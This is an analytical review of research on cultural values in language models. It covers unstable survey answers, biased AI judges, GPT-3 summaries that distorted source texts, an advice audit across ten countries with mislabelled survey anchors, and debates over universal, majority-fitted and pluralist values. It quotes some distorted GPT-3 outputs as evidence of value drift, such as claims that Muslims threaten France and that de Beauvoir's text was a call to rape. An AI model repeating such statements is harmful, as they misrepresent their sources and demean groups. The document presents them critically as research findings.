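Several studies reviewed in *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that multiple-choice answers can depend on features unrelated to values. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Paraphrasing the question, putting irrelevant text before it, or requiring a choice from a fixed scale can also change their answers. Some researchers record the option with the highest first-token probability instead of reading the reply. For some models, that option differs from the written answer more than half the time.

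This instability could explain part of the effect of prompt language. If translating a prompt changes a model's answers more or less at random, the answers will differ between languages, but not in the way people's answers do. The survey study found roughly this pattern when it changed only the language of the prompt.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, an average of 87% of the responses to a prompt matched the most common one, even though the researchers varied the temperature and the general instructions. But the wording of each question stayed the same within a language, so the study did not test whether paraphrasing a question would change the responses. The study also excluded replies that did not answer the question. Most models gave few such replies, but they were most common on national pride and abortion, where cultural differences are especially interesting.

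Free text doesn't solve the problem, because the neutral point depended so much on the wording of the prompt. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many wordings. Amayuelas and colleagues split each group of ten neutral passages in half and compared the results. The averages across all 11 models for each language and topic correlated at 0.87 between the halves. For individual models in each language and topic, the correlation was only 0.40. The study can therefore support claims about how models in general respond to Arabic prompts about democracy, but not about how a particular model responds.

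### AI judges and wording that reveals the language

Researchers often use models as judges because hundreds of thousands of answers are too many to read by hand. A judge may favour its own writing or misinterpret the instructions. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models judge whether pairs of passages for and against a position were equally helpful. Google's Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 97.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Cohere's Command A rated its own passages even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two did. It also seemed to apply the refusal scale backwards.

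The three judges did agree that gender, immigration and climate change were the least even-handed topics and that the imbalance usually favoured the case for the position. This agreement makes the pattern more credible than any one judge's percentage. The neutral points didn't depend on a judge, and the researchers checked them against three human raters, in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. The program's scores matched the raters' only moderately for individual passages (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two English raters), but better for topic averages (0.51 to 0.77).

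Negru and colleagues also used the four models they were testing to judge what each debate statement revealed about values. Human checkers accepted about 95% of the models' judgments about which dimensions each statement was relevant to. The checkers disagreed considerably with each other about the scores for some dimensions, including power distance and individualism, though their median was closer to the models' median.

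Li and colleagues argue that if the same judges assess both versions of a story, their biases should cancel in the comparison. This works only if the judges are biased in the same way in both languages. A judge that associates Arabic with hospitality might mark an Arabic answer as warm and an equivalent English answer as neutral. The judge in the Claude study could identify the language of each conversation from the text. Polite language was one of the signs of warmth in Hindi and Arabic, but some polite forms are just normal usage. Part of the difference in warmth could therefore come from grammar and convention.

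Translating every answer into one language before judging, as the political audits did, hides the script and polite verb endings but not names, places or institutions. An answer that mentions Diwali or a Moscow district still suggests its original language, and awkward translated phrasing can also reveal it. Researchers could replace such details with neutral ones, although this might remove some of the cultural content they want to measure. They could also ask judges to guess the original language. If the judges guessed no better than chance and the difference in values remained, the judges' knowledge of the language could not explain the difference.

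Amayuelas and colleagues avoid this problem for the neutral point, because their program never compares passages in different languages. Their weak point is the prompts, which use 1,770 short phrases that Claude Opus 4.7 translated from English, once for each language. When other models checked the translations, two kinds of test both flagged 94 of the 225 words and phrases used to assign a model a side, such as "promoting" or "critical of". Some of these may be correct translations that were translated back into English as synonyms, but the human review is incomplete. A second, independent translation of the same phrases would show how much of the language effect depends on the first translator's choices.

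## Where a model's values clash with those of its texts and users

A model's values can clash with those of a text it handles, as when its summary of a law changes which value the law puts first. They can also clash with a user's, as when it advises a woman about her career and her parents' wishes but ranks the two differently than she does. One model may also serve communities that disagree with each other, such as French voters who support the ban on headscarves in state schools and Muslim families who oppose it.

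### Nagel's types of conflict

The philosopher Thomas Nagel sorted conflicts between values by whether they could be resolved. In 2022, Johnson and colleagues proposed using his categories to classify such conflicts in language models. A *contingent* conflict arises only because of circumstances, while a *noncontingent* conflict would remain in any circumstances because the values cannot be fully realised together.

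Nagel (2001), in *Pluralism and Coherence*, divides noncontingent conflicts between values into two kinds. In an *incompatibility*, pursuing one value interferes with pursuing another. Nobody can live both a rural and an urban life, for example, but a farmer need not think city life is wrong. In an *opposition*, holding either value means condemning the other, as with Christian humility and the pagan virtues of assertion and power. Johnson and colleagues call these weak and strong conflicts.

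Suppose an eldest child gets a job offer abroad while her ageing parents need regular help. If a visa for her parents would solve the problem, the conflict is contingent. If she values both living among her relatives and making a life somewhere new, the conflict is weak, because no visa would give her both. It becomes strong if her family thinks leaving is selfish and her friends think staying is servile. Nagel lists individualism and communitarianism among such oppositions. He allows that people might moderate these values until they no longer condemned each other, but agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that some oppositions cannot be resolved.

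A model can usually avoid a clash with a text by summarizing it faithfully, because it can report a value without endorsing it, as a journalist reports a speech. Advice is harder because the user can follow only one course of action. In *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977), Nagel describes this as a mismatch between many kinds of value and the "singleness of decision", and doubts that a general ranking of values could settle it. A model can describe both options, but if it recommends one, it takes a side. When communities disagree, the model can often answer each separately, but not if they have to share one text, such as an encyclopedia article on French secularism.

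### The GPT-3 summaries

*Value drift* is a change in the values of a text when a model summarises, translates or rewrites it. Johnson and colleagues looked for it in GPT-3 in 2021, before the model's public release. Between them, the seven researchers were citizens or residents of about ten countries and spoke six languages. Each chose well-known texts from cultures they had lived in, mostly political or activist texts with a clear embedded value. They favoured texts whose values differed from majority opinion in the United States.

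The researchers gave each text to the largest version of GPT-3 with one of two instructions from OpenAI's templates. One added "TL;DR", internet shorthand for a summary, and the other asked for a version a second grader could understand. The researchers then discussed the outputs as a group, decided whether the value in the text had changed, and compared any changes with surveys such as the World Values Survey (WVS).

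Johnson and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had run each test three to five times. The 2026 revision gives higher numbers, usually six runs for English texts and ten to twelve for others. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis that includes the revised study, explains that she rewrote the paper and re-examined the raw data. The revision reports these results:

| Text | Runs | Outputs that kept the original values |
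|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French report on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 |

The firearms law dates from 1996, the year a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. It treats owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. One summary described the law as a step toward confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against it. Another blamed the Greens, a political party. Johnson and colleagues link the reversal to American attitudes. In the WVS, 28.3% of Americans had carried a knife, gun or other weapon for security, compared with 4.7% of Australians.

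The passage from de Beauvoir describes the average Western man's ideal woman, who resists him intelligently but finally lets him persuade her. De Beauvoir is criticising this fantasy, but the excerpt contains no explicit disapproval. One output turned it into dating advice that women find "nice guys" boring and want dangerous men. Another contained the claim that Western men want equals and Western women want superiors, repeated up to the length limit. A third copied the French passage and added that the text was a call to rape.

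Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, gave her speech in 2015 to defend admitting large numbers of refugees. The excerpt describes the fears that refugees endure and grounds Germany's treatment of them in its constitution. GPT-3's outputs varied so much that the researchers ran this test 20 times. They counted 6 faithful outputs, 10 changed ones, and 5 that were irrelevant or made little sense. These add up to 21, so at least one count is wrong. One output, written as if by the speaker, favoured limiting immigration for humanitarian and economic reasons. Another accepted a duty to help refugees but added that they might become dangerous if Germans treated them badly.

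The French text came from an official 2003 commission. It presents *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism, as a value that unites the nation and protects individual freedom. One English output described the French government as not being a democracy and expressed fear that Islamism would lead to civil war. A French output included the claim that many people agree Muslims are a threat to France.

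The French version of the de Beauvoir test also had to give the second grader a gender. The English term has none, but French requires either *un élève* (a boy) or *une élève* (a girl). In 2022, Johnson and colleagues reported that this choice produced a vastly different response. The two outputs printed in the revision are near-copies of the passage that differ by one negation, so the ideal woman submits freely in one and does not submit freely in the other. GPT-3 picked its words partly at random under these settings, so a single pair of outputs cannot show that the pupil's gender caused the difference.

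GPT-3 also changed the values in some other texts. A Spanish minister's speech presented feminism and the LGBTI movement as allies, but an output said that LGBTI people were not feminists. From the marriage clause in the Philippine constitution, GPT-3 produced outputs about heterosexuality. It preserved the values in other texts, including a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement. It preserved those in a Colombian Indigenous manifesto mostly because it repeated the text instead of summarising it.

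### Were the new values American?

These examples are good evidence that value drift occurred. The stronger claim in both papers' titles, that GPT-3 had an "American accent", needs evidence that the changes went in a particular direction.

With so few runs, even the rate of drift is uncertain. One reversal in six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. In the 2026 revision, Johnson and colleagues compare their method to beachcombing and argue that even rare failures matter when millions of people use a model. This is a fair reason to publish an alarming output, but it does not establish that such outputs have a common source.

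A more serious problem is that the researchers deliberately favoured texts that departed from mainstream American opinion, so even random changes would tend to bring the texts closer to it. Texts with typically American values would have been a useful control, since those values should survive better than others if GPT-3 leaned toward them. The two texts by Americans were both activist. GPT-3 preserved the values in Burke's speech but, when given Malcolm X's 1964 speech "The Ballot or the Bullet", repeatedly produced claims that the Democrats were the party of the Ku Klux Klan.

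The researchers also looked for matching American attitudes after seeing the outputs, and some of the matches are weak. For Merkel's speech, they note that 32% of Americans believed immigration increases unemployment, while 49.9% of Germans disagreed. One figure measures agreement and the other disagreement, so they cannot show how far apart the countries are. For de Beauvoir, they cite a survey in which 25% of Americans but only 8% of French people agreed that women often invent or exaggerate claims of abuse or rape. That attitude makes light of rape, so it hardly matches an output that condemns a text as a call to rape.

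In the secularism test, Johnson and colleagues treat two very different outputs as American. They attribute hostility to Muslims to American discourse after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and criticism of French secularism to American ideas of religious freedom. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but if both are accepted, few changes would count against the hypothesis.

Several outputs could just as easily have come from debates in the countries where the texts were written. Horst Seehofer, who led the Bavarian sister party of Merkel's CDU, campaigned for an upper limit on refugees. The French far right has long presented Islam as a threat to France. Some Australians oppose their country's gun laws, and the output about the firearms law addressed Australian citizens. GPT-3's training data contained far more English than German or French, but it included some of both.

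Limited ability is another possible explanation. GPT-3 handled Lithuanian so badly that its version of a speech about Soviet deportations described deportation as a right of the Lithuanian people. If a model cannot follow a text or detect its irony, it may instead repeat familiar phrases about its subject. Those phrases would reflect the training data, but the original value would have been lost through misunderstanding. The English translations may also have contributed. In one printed version of Merkel's excerpt, she says that most of us know the exhaustion of flight, when she actually said that most of us fortunately do not.

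OpenAI also updated the model during the tests without documenting the changes, and nobody can repeat the study on the original version. Researchers could test the hypothesis on current models by removing place names from the outputs and asking readers in several countries to judge where each output's outlook comes from, without telling them what result the researchers expect. Until someone does this, the GPT-3 tests are better evidence that summaries can lose a text's values than that they replace those values with American ones.

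### The stability of UN texts

The 2026 revision adds the hopeful finding that texts many nations had negotiated seemed to keep their values. Johnson and colleagues suggest that shared authorship or careful, neutral language may protect those values. Their main example is an excerpt from the UN convention on discrimination against women, which gives women and men the same right to decide how many children to have and when.

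In 2022, however, Johnson and colleagues listed the same convention among the texts whose values had changed, and described the outputs for it as leaning toward "pro-life" views on abortion. None of the eight outputs in the revision leans that way. One states that abortion is a human right, which goes further than the excerpt. Another claims that the UN's opinions about how to treat women are all bad. The revision does not explain the discrepancy. Its count is probably more reliable, because it followed a re-examination of the raw data and readers can check the printed outputs. But the revision also includes the output about abortion in an appendix of altered values, so the count of seven out of eight depends on how strictly one judges the outputs.

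The other example is a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, which requires everyone involved with AI systems to obey environmental law and reduce the systems' carbon footprint. Both papers report that the recommendation's values were preserved. The printed outputs do keep its concern for the climate, but they turn an obligation into a hope. Several praise AI as a tool for conservation or for fighting climate change, and none mentions the legal duty.

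If the UN convention really is more stable, the reason may be that its values were common in GPT-3's training text, rather than that governments negotiated it. English-language writing often discusses equal rights. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights would help separate the two explanations. African governments negotiated it too, but it includes duties that are less prominent in Western rights documents, such as respecting one's parents at all times and supporting them in need. If negotiation protects a text, summaries should keep these duties as reliably as they keep equal rights.

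### An audit of advice in ten countries

Clashes with users are now more common than failed summaries like GPT-3's, because many people ask chatbots for personal advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and a manager who is making a mistake.

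For the United States, the prompts were in English and named no country. For each of nine other countries, there were three versions:

- in the country's language, with no country named
- in the country's language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- in English, with the same sentence

With ten dilemmas and three models, this produced 840 replies. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared the average of the two scores with an "anchor", a WVS result converted to the same scale:

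anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average answer − lowest possible answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

gap = judges' average score − anchor

For the arranged marriage, the anchor comes from question 45 of the WVS, which has three answers, coded 1, 2 and 3. Americans averaged 1.56, which gives an anchor of 1 + 4 × 0.56 ÷ 2, or about 2.1. If the judges scored the advice to an American at 4.2, the gap would be +2.1, meaning the advice was more individualist than the survey result.

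The average gap across all replies was +0.76. It was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western, individualist advice to people whose societies put family and community first. He attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented.

### Problems with the survey anchors

The audit labels question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce. But in the list of questions that the World Values Survey (2023) published for the same wave, question 45 asks about greater respect for authority. The question about divorce is number 185. Most of the other labels are wrong too:

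| WVS question | Label in the audit | Actual subject | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| 45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
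| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |

The anchors suggest that the audit used the wrong data, not just the wrong labels. On "gender roles", Germany scores as less individualist than Nigeria, which would be very surprising for views about working wives but not for trust in universities. On "authority", China has the lowest possible score and Mexico the highest, which fits high trust in government in China and low trust in Mexico. American answers on respect for authority in the World Values Survey (2024) give almost exactly the audit's American anchor for "divorce" (2.13 against 2.10). Eight of the ten dilemmas therefore appear to have anchors from the wrong questions.

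Even the correct survey questions would be only a rough match for the dilemmas. For example, the audit uses the importance of religion in people's lives as a guide to whether they would advise an anxious relative to see a therapist, and it is a poor one. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to survey topics, and its choices agreed substantially with his. This check could not detect that the question numbers belonged to other topics.

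The audit reports average scores and anchors separately, so readers can see where each country's gap comes from. Small differences from the published gaps are due to rounding.

| Country | Advice score | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
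| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although Jeripity Venkata says India's is the second largest. By this measure, the models are much more individualist than Americans, and the average gap for the other nine countries is only about 0.12 larger than the American one. Part of the overall gap may come from subtracting one scale from another, because a judge's score of 3 and a survey anchor of 3 need not mean the same thing.

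Nigeria's gap has another problem. The audit used English for Nigeria, so a third of the "Nigerian" replies answered English prompts that named no country. These prompts were identical to the American ones, and nothing in them indicated that the user was supposed to be Nigerian. When the prompt did name Nigeria, the score fell from about 4.2 to 3.8.

### Does the Japanese result show a stereotype?

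The models' advice to Japanese users scored almost the same as their advice to Mexican and Chinese users. Japan stands out only because its anchor is the highest of the ten. On four of the dilemmas, the anchor is 5.00, the individualist extreme. Two of these anchors depend on the unimportance of religion, and the other two on question 45, which asks about greater respect for authority. In the World Values Survey (2023), 80.6% of Japanese respondents considered greater respect for authority a bad thing, compared with 12.1% of Americans. This difference has little to do with divorce. By the audit's formula, the Japanese answers should give an anchor of about 4.6, not 5.00.

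The gap in Japan was still negative (−0.48) after Jeripity Venkata removed the three dilemmas about marriage and gender. But only two of the remaining seven dilemmas, the ones about religion, had an anchor from the intended question.

Adding "I am from Japan" to a Japanese prompt lowered the score from 3.90 to 3.63, which offers some support for the idea that the models make assumptions about Japanese people. However, a similar sentence lowered the score more for Mexico (4.05 to 3.52) and Nigeria (4.17 to 3.77), and made almost no difference for Germany. The models may therefore assume that people from many non-Western countries are more collectivist, with no stereotype specific to Japan. To show that the assumption about Japan is outdated, researchers would need to know how Japanese people today would advise someone with the same problem.

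### What the audit can support

The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575. If their errors are independent, the average of two such judges has a reliability of about 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This is adequate for averages over hundreds of replies, but not for judging a single one. The correlation does not show whether the judges share a bias. If both scored every reply half a point too high, the true average gap would be 0.26 instead of 0.76.

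The judges were also given the user's country but not the dilemma. A judge that associates India with collectivism might score the same advice lower for India than for Germany. Native speakers could test for this bias by scoring the replies without being told the country, though the language would often reveal the country anyway.

The dilemmas favour individualist answers, although Jeripity Venkata describes them as symmetric. The student who wants to leave a degree hates it, is failing and feels suffocated, the wife does not want to give up her career, and the person with anxiety genuinely needs help. A parent in a collectivist society might well tell that student to leave. Survey answers show what people value in general, not how they would advise someone in distress, and the audit had no human advice for comparison.

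Some results do not depend on the anchors. The average advice score was about 3.8, and only the advice for India was close to the midpoint of 3. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly each reply promoted personal autonomy, giving an average of about 4.6 out of 5. All three models had the same anchors, so the anchors do not affect the differences between models either. Gemini's replies scored more than 0.4 points lower than those of Claude and GPT-5.4.

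The dilemmas can also be compared by adding the average anchors back to the published gaps, which gives scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 for challenging a manager. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned caution at work from professional advice, such as guides for human resources staff. The caution could also reflect the user's self-interest because, according to the prompt, objecting could seriously damage their career.

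The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that three widely used models tend to emphasise personal choice in family matters, but it does not reliably show how much this advice differs from the values of Nigerians, Indians or Japanese people.

### Effects on users

A clash of values does little harm to a user who notices it and ignores the advice. The GPT-3 tests and the advice audit did not observe any users, so they cannot show how often this happens. Jeripity Venkata nevertheless worries that chatbots could nudge people in collectivist societies toward values that don't fit their own culture. Johnson and colleagues warned in 2022 of a feedback loop in which models entrench dominant values and drown out those of minorities.

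The nudge requires people to act on the advice, but the loop could occur without anyone changing their mind, as long as people publish what a model wrote and developers train later models on it. Readers could catch value drift in a summary by checking the original, but many people ask for a summary to avoid reading it.

People who ask for advice usually know what their families think, and they can argue with the reply. A Nigerian student may ask a chatbot because she wants a view from outside her family. Researchers could measure the effect of advice by randomly assigning people with real dilemmas to models that differ in how much they emphasise personal choice. Months later, they could ask the participants what they decided, whether they regretted it, and how their relatives reacted.

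## Whether and how a model's values should fit each culture

A developer who finds that a model's values vary by language can try to remove the differences, leave them alone, or shape them to fit each culture better. Anthropic found that Claude was warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, but as of July 2026 it wasn't sure how much of this variation was desirable. Claude's constitution describes core values, such as honesty and warmth, but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic thinks deciding this would require weighing the views of the people who speak each language.

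### The same values in every language

Universalists want a model to apply the same values in every language. OpenAI takes this view of its basic rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes human safety and human rights as paramount to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says these basic rules apply everywhere it deploys its models and limit what it will change for a particular country.

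The best argument for universalism is equal treatment. Two people with identical business plans deserve equally honest assessments, whatever language they write in. Language is also poor evidence of what someone values. A person who writes in Arabic may be a Coptic Christian in Cairo or an atheist student in Paris.

But someone has to choose the universal values, and Johnson and colleagues warn that universalising one ethical tradition may entrench values that already dominate, such as American individualism. They note that critics have accused even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values. The Declaration's history gives some support to both its critics and its defenders. Its drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, but Saudi Arabia abstained from the vote in 1948, partly because it objected to the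 article on marriage.

### Values fitted to the local majority

Another view is that a model should reflect the values of most people where it is used. One argument for this is that an unadapted model keeps its existing Western lean, so it is not neutral. A community may also reasonably want some control over a tool that advises its children. Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026) describes Qatar's effort to build its own model and presents the main challenge as making AI understand the communities it serves.

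Few developers openly argue that a model should adopt the values of a community's majority, which is a stronger aim than understanding the community. However, a good deal of research assumes this aim. A study that counts a model as improved whenever it moves closer to a country's survey average treats that average as the target. Johnson and colleagues reject this use of the World Values Survey. They treat the survey as evidence of the norms people express, not of what anyone ought to endorse.

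It can also be hard to say who the local majority is. Most of Qatar's residents are foreign workers, so a model that fitted the majority of residents might not suit Qatari citizens. Building a model locally doesn't guarantee a good fit either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared three models' answers on the importance of God with those of people in China, Slovakia and the United States. The worst match was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. Its answers were off by about four points on a ten-point scale, because it kept giving fairly religious answers on behalf of a largely secular population.

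### Value pluralism

Value pluralists hold that there are several real values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Johnson and colleagues contrast this with monism, which recognises a single ultimate moral truth, and with relativism, which denies that shared standards are possible. A relativist has no grounds to criticise parents who force their daughter to marry in a culture that approves of it. A pluralist can believe that family loyalty and personal choice both matter, and still condemn forced marriage. Johnson and colleagues add that legitimate values need not be equal, since some may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to a situation.

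A developer can be a universalist about a model's behaviour without being a monist, for example by deciding that the model should recognise the same range of competing values in every language. In practice, universalists and pluralists disagree mostly about how much of a model's behaviour to fix in advance and how much to leave to users.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

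- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective a user or developer selects.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural adaptation and personalisation, which steers a model toward the values of one user, as uses of steerability. The two can conflict when a user disagrees with her own culture.

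### Advice on an arranged marriage

Suppose a 24-year-old woman in India tells a chatbot in Hindi that her parents have found her a suitable husband. Her whole family expects her to accept, but she doesn't want to. She asks what she should do.

A universalist model would give her refusal the same weight as a Swedish woman's. This protects her if the shared value is consent, which the Universal Declaration requires for any marriage. It helps her less if the developer has in effect made following one's heart the universal advice, because refusing may lose her a home or her parents' support. But the same values can lead to different advice in different circumstances, so a universalist model could support her refusal and still help her plan for consequences that a Swedish woman would be unlikely to face.

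A model fitted to the majority would probably lean toward advising acceptance, and it would do worst for the people most likely to ask. Suppose 80% of young people in her community would gladly accept such a match and 20% would not, but the reluctant ones are four times as likely to consult a chatbot. Then half of those who ask are reluctant, and the model gives every one of these reluctant people the majority's answer. Fitting a model to the majority would also fail a woman in Stockholm who wants her parents to find her a husband.

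An Overton-pluralistic answer would explain the reasons for accepting, refusing, or asking for time to get to know the man. A steerable model could reason from the woman's own priorities, for example by helping her refuse in a way that preserves her relationship with her parents. Distributional pluralism would be absurd here because the model would randomly tell four in five women to accept and the rest to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks such as simulating a population or testing a survey.

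The case becomes harder if the state controls the local text. If the woman's government wanted more births, it might fill the newspapers with happy young couples and censor women who write about refusing a match. A model fitted to this text would give her the government's view as if it were her neighbours'. This danger is realistic, since a few thousand scripted Chinese news articles were enough to change a model's political answers. Surveys can help, but people may not answer frankly if they fear the authorities.

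Censorship is also a problem for pluralists, because a model cannot present views it was never trained on. Developers could look for these views in emigrants' writing, though people who leave a country often differ from those who stay. Universalism has an advantage here, because a rule about consent does not depend on what the local press publishes.

### Who sets the limits

Under pluralism, someone must still decide which answers are acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They also allow for further restrictions, such as safety rules. If a developer counts 10% of a population as significant, and 15% think parents may force a daughter to marry, that view counts as reasonable unless the developer rules it out. Setting the threshold too low can also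 create false balance, where a weak view is presented as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models struggle to do this.

Companies are uneasy about this role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still wrote its own red-line principles.

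Johnson argues in her thesis that evaluation should reveal whose values a system expresses, not prescribe which values it should have. That would make a developer's choices easier to criticise, but it would not settle what a model should tell the woman.

The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the other two positions. A universalist developer chooses all the values, and a developer who fits the model to the majority's values chooses the population, the survey and the questions. A pluralist developer can leave more of the decision to the user. Pluralism therefore seems the best of the three positions for dissenters, as long as its limits are few, public and protect consent.

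### Naming a culture in the prompt

The easiest way to adapt a model is cultural framing, such as an instruction to answer as someone from Vietnam. This assumes that the model has already learned how Vietnamese people think and that the instruction is enough to bring it out. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites work by Tao and colleagues in which framing improved the fit for 71% to 81% of countries in later GPT models. It did not help for the rest, and some of the lean toward Western values remained.

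More detailed framing can be more effective. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared a one-line instruction with a profile built from a country's typical WVS answers. The profile brought models closer to the survey results, especially for Vietnam and India, though neither prompt made a statistically significant difference in Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers asked Llama survey questions directly, the profile raised its refusal rate from 10% to 30%.

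Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, question the assumption that models already have the knowledge they need. They used a language model to label 5.6 million texts from public datasets according to whether they had cultural content:

| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12% |
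| UltraFeedback | Preference ratings | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Example answers from a multilingual community | 68% |

Much of the decline in cultural content from pretraining to post-training occurs because post-training data contains so much mathematics and science. The decline probably looks steeper than it is, because the researchers labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from post-training, and a long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a short question does. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as cultural. In every dataset, most of the cultural content was factual or general, and relatively little was about preferences or social dynamics.

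Sahu and colleagues also found that adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but after a point, it no longer raised the share of cultural content. Aya's high share shows that how developers collect data can matter more than the number of languages.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the model itself, so users don't have to name their culture each time. Developers often use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate set, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures, using WVS answers from that culture. They then tested whether the adapted models could judge which texts people in each culture would find offensive.

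If the adapters had learned distinct cultures, the Korean adapter should have done best on Korean texts, the Turkish one on Turkish texts, and so on. The researchers measured this as:

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter ÷ score of the best adapter)

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the Turkish one scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. With survey data alone, the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76. The average rose to 0.89 when the researchers added NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, but returned to 0.76 when they also added Wikipedia articles. The gains from NormAd were smaller in Google's Gemma (0.81 to 0.83) and Alibaba's Qwen (0.92 to 0.94).

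The measure is flawed because ten identical adapters would tie for best on every culture and get a perfect score of 1, even though they had learned no differences between cultures. Qwen's high scores may therefore partly reflect adapters that hardly differ.

Survey training also affected answers on subjects such as mathematics and chemistry. The base version of Llama scored 35 on a general knowledge test before the training. Afterwards, its scores ranged from 20 with the Turkish adapter to 49 with the Bengali one. Some of the difference may reflect how well the model followed the test's instructions, since training also changed how often it gave unusable answers.

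*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested a narrower intervention. The researchers divided respondents in three countries into 63 groups by sex, age and education, and found the five groups that the Polish model Bielik matched worst, all of them American. They fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 examples, each pairing a description of one of these groups with its most common answer to a World Values Survey question. They left all questions about religion out of the training examples, then tested the model on the importance of God. Their method assumes that people's values are correlated, so that answers about politics and family help predict religious views.

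The average misfit for the five American groups fell by 16.8%, but the five groups the model matched worst were now all made up of older Chinese people. Improving the fit for one population had apparently worsened it for another, which an overall average would have hidden.

### Preferences of native speakers

Surveys record what people believe in general, but developers can also ask people which answers they want from a chatbot. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected 3,490 questions related to Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers rated answers to them, mostly from nine language models, for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then used the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question to train four smaller models. The table shows average scores out of 10 on separate test questions, before and after training:

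| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models with a stronger grasp of a culture benefit more from native ratings. Mistral, which started low, fits this pattern, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most in Chinese. The native ratings also worked better than general-purpose preference data, even though that data had 3 to 17 times as many examples.

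The method assumes that a few people can judge what is appropriate for a whole culture. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators produced the main ratings. Additional annotators agreed with them closely, which suggests that most of the questions, such as how to behave as a guest, had fairly settled answers. Annotators would probably agree much less on whether the woman in India should marry.

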